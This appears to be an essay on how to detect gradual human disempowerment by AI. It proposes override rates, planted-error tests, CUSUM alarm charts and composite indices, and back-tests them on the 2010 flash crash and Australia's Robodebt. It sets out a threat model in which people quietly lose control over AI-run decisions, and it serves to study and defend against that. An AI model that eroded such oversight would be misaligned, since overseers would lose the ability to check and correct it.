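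Part of that increase may reflect better reporting, because registers can be very incomplete. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public bodies which AI systems they used or were testing. They named 433 systems, and about 5% of these were in the national register. The American inventory excludes the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Even a complete register would list systems rather than decisions, so a tool that labels museum photographs and one that screens every benefit claim would each get one entry. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and responsibility for public procurement, but the title doesn't show how many contracts it decides. Registers are also likely to miss the use of AI for drafting. There may be no entry when a police officer uses a general chatbot to write a report or a judge uses one to outline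 a ruling.

Registers would be far more useful if each entry gave the number of decisions the system made or drafted that year, how many of them staff changed, and how many people appealed successfully. Suppose a benefits office handles 200,000 claims with an AI system and staff change 8,000 of its decisions. The following year it handles 400,000 and they change 4,000. The override rate has fallen from 4% to 1%, either because the system improved or because staff stopped checking. If successful appeals rose from 1% of decisions to 3%, it would be more likely that staff had stopped checking. But appeals take months, and people who don't understand a decision may never contest it.

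Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. Changes in complexity would be hard to interpret, because laws were growing longer well before AI, and AI tools may help people read them.

### Text, images and music

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much widely consumed content people make and how much AI makes. The restriction to widely consumed content matters because AI's share of what is produced can be much larger than its share of what people consume. In November 2025, the French music-streaming service Deezer reported that 34% of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated, up from 10% in January, but that these tracks drew only about 0.5% of streams. Deezer considered up to 70% of those streams fraudulent, with bots used to generate royalties, so real listeners'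 plays of AI tracks may have made up as little as 0.15% of all streams.

Estimates for text show a similar gap. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran 65,000 web articles through an AI detector and estimated that AI wrote about half of new articles by late 2024. People still wrote most of the articles in Google's search results. Detectors cannot reliably classify an article that a person wrote from an AI outline, and their accuracy can change as models improve. If the true AI share rose from 50% to 70% while the share of AI articles that the detector caught dropped from 95% to 60%, the measured AI share would fall from about 48% to 42%.

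There is no comparable count for images. Watermarks identify only images from companies that add them, and people can often remove the watermarks. Deezer's figures are probably the best of these measures, but they cover only one company, which decides when to publish them.

### Human authority in the armed forces

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the argument to armies, where human control may decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority. They suggest that methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect this decline "before the worse impacts occur", once researchers have defined disempowerment more clearly. They offer no data or procedure, and do not claim that the methods would work before authority was lost.

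In a hypothetical army, officers must approve every target that software proposes. Over a year, one team goes from approving 20 targets a day to approving 200. The time spent on each target falls from 15 minutes to 90 seconds, and the share rejected falls from 10% to 1%. The officers' formal authority has not changed, but a statistical test for changes in trend would flag all three series. The test would not show whether the software had improved, the officers had stopped scrutinizing the targets, or a war had made everyone busier.

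Some of the most important decisions are too rare for this approach. In September 1983, a Soviet computer system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. An officer might face one such alarm in a career, so nobody could calculate a meaningful override rate. Armies could instead run unannounced exercises with simulated false alarms and count how many officers reject them.

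No army is known to publish such figures. Fujimoto and Benz argue that rival countries might each benefit from insisting that the other keep people in control. That would give them a reason to exchange results. But each would also have a reason to lie, and checking the results would require access to very secret systems.

### Late warnings or the only ones that matter

Some would say that only indicators for whole economies and governments measure what people fear. Every insurer in a country could pass its yearly test of working for a week without AI while wages shrank to a tenth of national income, because new firms in other industries hired nobody. Most people would then have lost their economic leverage, even though records from individual organisations looked healthy.

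The case against relying on economic indicators such as labour's share of income is that they change too late and have too many causes. By the time AI has visibly reduced labour's share, firms have already reorganised and workers have less power to demand a response. Tariffs, tax avoidance and a chip boom also affect labour's share, so people could argue for years about whether AI was responsible.

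The disagreement depends partly on what the warning is for. Labour's share is a late sign of automation, but it could be an early sign of political neglect, since in Kulveit and colleagues' account governments need their citizens less before they start treating them worse. The cause of the fall then matters less, because any government that gets little revenue from wages has the same temptation to neglect its citizens. The Task Force similarly used infant mortality to identify vulnerable countries, not to predict the month of a crisis.

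| What people contribute | Best current measure | Delay | Value as a slow indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Labour's share of income | About two months | Usable |
| Taxes | Wages' share of tax revenue | Weeks for a rough figure, two years for detail | Usable |
| Official decisions | Public registers of algorithms | A year or more | Poor until they count decisions |
| Culture | AI's share of music streams and web articles | Irregular | Fair for music, poor for text, none for images |
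| Choices about spending | None | – | Not measured |
| Military judgement | None in public | – | Not measured |

### Whether governments still respond

None of these figures measures whether a government does what its citizens want. Democracy indices come closest, but they mainly record institutions and freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue while officials increasingly rely on AI to advise them and carry out policy.

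Political scientists have occasionally measured government responsiveness to citizens directly. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that average citizens' preferences made almost no difference after accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans agree on most issues, which makes it hard to tell whose views influenced policy.

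Repeating this every year would produce a very noisy indicator. Gilens and Page's data included about 80 proposals per year. If 40 were popular and 40 unpopular, and the government adopted 40% of the popular ones and 20% of the others, the margin of error on that 20-point gap would also be about 20 points. Combining ten years of data would reduce it to about six points, but a government could then stop responding to its citizens years before the data confirmed it. A government that used AI to shape public opinion would also score well, because people would want what it already planned to do.

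Testing how officials treat people the state depends on less would be quicker. Researchers have often sent officials identical requests under different names and compared the replies, for example to detect racial discrimination. They could do the same with requests that differ only in whether the sender mentions having a job or living on benefits. If they repeated the test every year, each round would show within weeks whether the gap in treatment had grown. The test would measure help with everyday problems rather than influence over policy. No government or research institute is known to run even this test regularly.

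## Turning slow trends into alarms

Override rates, planted-error tests and labour's share of income all provide a new figure every month, quarter or year. These series can serve as a warning only if we can tell a lasting change from ordinary ups and downs, preferably while the change is still small. Fujimoto and Benz hoped that time-series methods could do this for gradual disempowerment, and factories have used a suitable method for decades.

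### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from normal until the total is too large to put down to chance. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a software manual, recommends it for gradual drift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applies it to changes in the data that machine-learning systems receive. The calculation takes one line:

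S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is how far the latest figure is from its normal level, in standard deviations, with positive values in the worrying direction. The formula subtracts the allowance k each time so that ordinary variation does not build up. S never drops below zero, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit, h.

Suppose an insurer's staff normally override 4% of an AI system's recommendations, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points from month to month. After the third month, the average drops to about 3.6%. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart develops like this:

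| Month | Override rate | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.2% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.4% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.8% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 3.5% | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 3.7% | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 3.3% | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 3.6% | 1.0 | 4.25 |
| 11 | 3.7% | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 3.5% | 1.25 | 5.25: alarm |

No single month looks alarming. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm only when one month is at least three standard deviations below normal, would take 44 months on average to detect the same drop.

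The best value of k is half the shift the analyst most wants to catch. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that CUSUM is optimal for a shift of that size, and finds that a more elaborate modern chart does no better. Choosing h is a compromise between false alarms and delay. The software company SAS publishes tables of both. The version below is for k = 0.5 and a chart that detects change in one direction.

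| h | Average time between false alarms, one series | The same, 100 series | Time to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Time to detect half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 months | 3 months | 8 months | 27 months |
| 5 | 931 months | 9 months | 10 months | 38 months |
| 6 | 2,553 months | 26 months | 12 months | 51 months |

Watching for rises as well as falls roughly doubles the false alarms. At h = 5, one series then produces a false alarm every 465 months, and 100 series produce one about every five months. It may still be worth watching both directions, because a jump in overrides could mean the AI system has got worse.

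A higher limit suits anyone watching many series, because raising h from 5 to 6 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer and delays detection of a shift of one standard deviation by only two months. The chart is slow to detect very small shifts. At h = 5, it needs 142 months, almost twelve years, to detect a lasting drop of a quarter of a standard deviation. Setting k at 0.25 and h at 8 cuts that to 84 months, with a false alarm every 737 months.

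These figures assume that each month is independent of the last. In real records it often isn't, since a backlog in March tends to affect April, and this makes false alarms more frequent. Series from different firms may not be independent either. If 60 insurers use the same supplier and that supplier changes its software, all 60 charts could raise alarms within a few months of each other, and an analyst should count those alarms as one event.

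The alarm also does not show why overrides fell, so the sensible first response is a round of planted errors.

### When the decline is older than the records

A CUSUM chart needs a normal level to compare with. A factory can measure one while its machines are working properly, but an organisation may only start keeping records after people have begun handing over their work to AI.

Suppose the insurer's override rate starts at 4% and falls by 0.04 percentage points a month from the start of the records. An analyst who treats the first two years as normal will set the baseline at 3.5%, the average over that period. The decline also inflates the apparent standard deviation from 0.4 to about 0.49 points. If we ignore random variation, the chart raises an alarm in month 31, when the rate is below 2.8%. With the true starting level and standard deviation, it would have raised one in month 15,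 at 3.4%.

Updating the baseline makes a slow decline even harder to detect. If the insurer restarts its chart every January, with the previous year as the baseline, a decline of 0.02 percentage points a month raises S to only about 1.5 by December, and S then returns to zero. Over five years the override rate would fall from 4% to 2.8%, and the trend alone would never set off the alarm. CrisisWatch's arrows have an extreme version of this fault because they compare each month with the one before.

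The insurer could freeze the baseline, but that would preserve any problems already present when the records began. A better solution is a standard that doesn't depend on earlier results, such as requiring staff to catch 70% of planted errors. If the organisation still has records from before it used AI, those can also supply the normal level for some measures, such as the time taken to settle a difficult claim. Override rates have no such history because there was no AI system to override.

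### Slower recovery near a tipping point

CUSUM detects change but doesn't show whether a point of no return is close. One possible sign, which ecologists and climate scientists call critical slowing down, is that some systems take longer to recover from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. Looking for this sign doesn't require knowing where the tipping point is, which would help with loss of control over AI because nobody knows where that point is.

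Slow recovery is visible in ordinary data. If half of each month's deviation carries over into the next, a shock shrinks by half in one month. If 90% carries over, that takes between six and seven months. Each month's figure then resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation), and the series swings more widely because shocks accumulate. In this example, its variance roughly quadruples.

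The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately pushed living systems, including yeast, water fleas, cyanobacteria and a whole lake, towards collapse. Support also comes from historical records, such as traces of ancient climate shifts, but these are open to a serious objection.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated an animal population under constant conditions. Nothing was driving it towards a tipping point, but in 266 runs it died out by chance. In those runs, variance and autocorrelation had often risen beforehand, much more than in identical populations that survived. A population that dies out by chance has to suffer several bad periods in quick succession, which looks like slow recovery. Anyone who searches the data from before famous collapses can therefore find apparent warning signs even when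 no tipping point was approaching. Laboratory experiments avoid this error because researchers also keep the runs that did not collapse.

False alarms are a problem even when a tipping point is real. In a simulated case from *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a threshold set to catch 90% of approaching transitions produced a false-alarm rate of around 50%. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, note that some systems shift suddenly without slowing down first, and that slowing down doesn't always lead to a shift.

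A recent test on beehives shows how hard the method is to use outside the laboratory. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperatures recorded by sensors every 20 minutes inside ten hives in northern Italy. Five hives were heavily infested with parasitic mites and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived.

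| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The plain average did best, but ten hives are too few to establish that it is the better predictor. With five collapses and five survivals, the AUC is based on only 25 pairs of hives. Chance alone would give it a standard deviation of about 0.19, so none of these scores is clearly different from guessing. The simulations are more informative. In a model colony that was certain to reach a tipping point, the signals needed about 1,600 days of data to become statistically significant. A single year of data gave only brief signals, however often the researchers sampled the colony.

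Tipping points would be at least as hard to detect in organisations that use AI. As clerks lose practice, a firm may rely more on AI, which gives them even less practice, and this loop could plausibly have a tipping point. But the theory requires conditions to change slowly, and a supplier can replace its model overnight. Rising variance in how often clerks override the AI might therefore only reflect a series of software updates.

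Measuring recovery directly is more promising. Suppose an insurer's AI system occasionally fails for six hours. If staff took two days to clear the backlog in 2026, five in 2027 and eleven in 2028, the firm is clearly becoming less able to cope, whether or not there is a tipping point. Outages are too rare to provide regular measurements, but the insurer could switch the system off for an afternoon every quarter and time the recovery.

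### What a single score hides

A government tracking dozens of trends may want to combine them into one number. The best-known example in conflict research is the Fragile States Index, which the Fund for Peace, a Washington think tank, has published since 2005. It scores each country from 0 to 10 on twelve indicators, including the security forces, the economy, public services, human rights and divisions among the elite. The scores add up to a total out of 120, and higher totals mean greater fragility.

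Critics object that the equal weights have no justification and the indicators overlap, so a single problem can count several times. Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose insurer A scores 8 out of 10 for how closely people check decisions and 4 for how well they could work without AI, while insurer B scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, A looks safer, at 6.0 against 5.5. If the ability to work without AI counts double, A falls to 5.3 and B rises to 5.7.

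Adding scores also lets strengths cancel out a fatal weakness. A repressive government can get a reassuring total if its economy and public services score well. In the 2010 edition, the last before the Arab uprisings, Tunisia and Libya were both in the more stable half of the 177 countries ranked. The Fund for Peace itself advises readers to look at the separate indicators and at trends. That is good advice, but it weakens the case for publishing a total.

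The same thing could happen with AI. Imagine an insurer that scores 9 out of 10 on four safeguards and 0 on the fifth, because it has no clerks left who can settle a claim by hand. Its average is 7.2, slightly higher than that of a firm scoring 7 on all five. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give the insurer a zero. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index is a compromise, averaging a version that adds its components with one that multiplies them.

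The drawback of an alarm based on the worst score is that false alarms become more common as safeguards are added. If each of five safeguards has a 5% chance of looking deficient through measurement error, 23% of sound firms will appear to fail at least one. With twelve safeguards, 46% will.

It may work better to keep the charts separate and combine their alarms. A failed direct test, such as a week without AI, could trigger an audit alone. Cheaper indicators could trigger one only if two of their charts raised alarms within six months. Suppose 100 insurers each keep five charts at h = 5. Acting on every alarm would mean a false one about every two months across the group. Requiring a second alarm from the same insurer within that window would reduce this to about one every six years, if the charts were independent. Charts at one firm will not be fully independent, so false alarms would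 be more frequent than that, and waiting for a second alarm would also delay detection. Still, a real loss of oversight should affect more than one measure.

### Attempts at a disempowerment index

One group has set out to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, described the project in an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He named Deger Turan, the chief executive of the forecasting site Metaculus, and his co-author Jan Kulveit among those working on it. The group aimed to write questions concrete enough for experts and skilled forecasters to assign probabilities to. It seems to have published little since. In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, none of which covered disempowerment. The closest was an AI Diffusion Index of 21 questions about how quickly society is adopting AI.

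Another of the three, the U.S. Democracy Threat Index, shows how such an index could work. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* explains that the index combines forecasts of specific events, such as a 3.5% chance that a party would keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. The index rises when these probabilities rise, so it can move before anything has happened, whereas most statistics can only move afterwards. However, the questions have to stay the same for a rise to keep the same meaning. Astral Codex Ten counted 153 questions and Metaculus's list shows 40, so the set may have changed.

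Good questions about disempowerment are hard to write. Duvenaud once suggested tracking sexually transmitted infections, since a steep fall might mean that people had withdrawn from each other into virtual worlds, though better public health could also explain it. He compares people to a turkey that gains evidence of the farmer's goodwill with each day's feeding, until the farmer slaughters it. He also expects people to fight over definitions. If governments tracked the share of income going to humans, for instance, hybrids of people and machines might campaign to count as human.

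In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, listed what remained unsolved: finding a representative portfolio of indicators, accounting for important things that are hard to measure, and planning how to act on the results without encouraging people to improve only the figures. He said this was the project he most wished he could do himself, but that he was not trying to do it.

Other researchers have built pieces of an index:

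- *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formal definition for one person with an AI adviser. It takes what the person could have achieved without the adviser and subtracts what they can expect to achieve now, judging both by their original goals. The definition is clear, but outside a mathematical model nobody can observe the first quantity. It also sets aside the possibility that the adviser changes the person's goals.
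- *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how institutions lose capacity, assuming an erosion of 8% a year on the basis of research into outsourcing and reliance on AI. At that rate, half the capacity would be gone in about eight years. At the ends of the range it tests, 3% and 15%, the same loss would take 23 years or four, which is too wide a range for anyone to plan around.
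- *Tracking AI Influence* is a website that collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society.
- Knight First Amendment Institute's *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a compound measure of the power of those who shape AI. That would reveal companies gaining power over the public, but could miss a loss of influence that affected everyone equally.

Most of these are open to the objection, raised in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, that adoption figures do not separate uses of AI that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. The post recommends adding interviews and planted errors, and also suggests testing whether people can still predict what a system will do. An insurer could run this test cheaply by having clerks guess the AI's decision on 50 claims before seeing it. A falling success rate would suggest that the clerks were losing their understanding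 of the system they supervise. A commenter on the post points out that planted errors are limited too, because staff may spot a mistake and still not act on it, either because they fear liability or because their managers respond slowly.

Combining the measures into a single index is probably premature. There are no outcomes from which to set the weights and no agreement on what a rise would mean, so a published total would mostly reflect its designers' assumptions. For now, it would be more useful for every organisation to calculate the same set of separate measures in the same way. These could be combined later.

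### Testing the alarms on earlier automation

Researchers can't back-test these alarms on a loss of control over AI, but they can use cases from past decades in which people handed decisions to simpler machines and the outcome is known. For each case, they would pick the indicators first, then record when an alarm would have sounded and what it would have missed.

**The flash crash.** On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. American regulators traced the crash to an investment fund's program that was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts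 back and forth, which sharply raised trading volume and so made the program sell faster. In 14 seconds these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 net.

The obvious indicator is the share of trading done by high-frequency firms. The consultancy TABB Group estimated that it rose from about a fifth of US share trading in 2005 to about 60% in 2009. A CUSUM chart of monthly figures would probably have triggered an alarm by 2007. The alarm would have correctly warned that people were quickly handing trading over to programs, but it would not have helped predict when a crash would come, since markets then ran for about three years without one of this kind. It would also not have shown how the programs would react to each other. Trading volume, which people often take as a sign of a healthy market, wrongly suggested one on the day of the crash.

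A faster indicator remains in dispute. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara reported that their measure of one-sided trading was abnormally high before prices collapsed. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko recalculated it and found that it peaked after the crash and mostly followed trading volume. If regulators had adopted the measure in 2011 because of this one success, they would have relied on a signal that may not have existed.

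The crash was not a lasting loss of control, either. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall, exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators introduced pauses for individual shares. People could still undo the damage and change the rules, although few exchanges could have gone back to human traders. A good back-test would score the extent of delegation separately from the power to correct, because in this case delegation was extensive but people could still make corrections.

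In 2016, Australia automated its search for people who had received too much in benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly among 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits, with no income, in the second half. The system would assume they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits, and they would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year themselves, whereas the new system started about 20,000 cases a week.

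In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt based on this averaging was unlawful. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel".

This change would have been easy to detect statistically. The share of cases that a member of staff investigated must have fallen by many standard deviations at once, and a CUSUM chart detects a shift of five in under two months. The alarm would have come about three years before the government gave way. But ministers would have learned nothing new from it, because they had decided to remove staff from the process to save money. An index restricted to AI would have missed the change, because the averaging was simple arithmetic.

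Successful appeals would have been a weak signal of harm because many people paid or gave up. From early 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that the averaging did not prove a debt, but few outsiders could see the pattern because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level and the government did not challenge them in a higher forum. An auditor could have avoided this problem by recalculating a random sample of debts from payslips. In late 2016, a sample of 100 would have given an error rate accurate to within about ten percentage points. The sample would not have settled whether the method was legal. Government lawyers had already raised that question in 2014, and their warning failed because of how officials responded to it.

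These two cases can suggest indicators but can't validate them, because both are famous for going wrong. Choosing them repeats the mistake that Boettiger and Hastings described. Plenty of organisations automated just as quickly without disaster, such as tax offices that began filling in people's returns for them, and an alarm based on speed would have sounded there too. Duvenaud has run into the same problem in a project with Alec Radford, formerly of OpenAI. They train language models only on text from before a given date, such as 1930, and test their forecasts on later events. People usually ask such a model about a particular war because that war happened, so the question itself reveals the outcome.

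A fair back-test would start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as every automated programme in a national audit office's 2010 reports. One team would score the indicators using documents from the time, and another would judge how each programme turned out without seeing the scores. If 20 programmes had failed and 60 had not, chance alone would give the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.075, so an indicator would have to reach roughly 0.65 before there was much reason to trust it.
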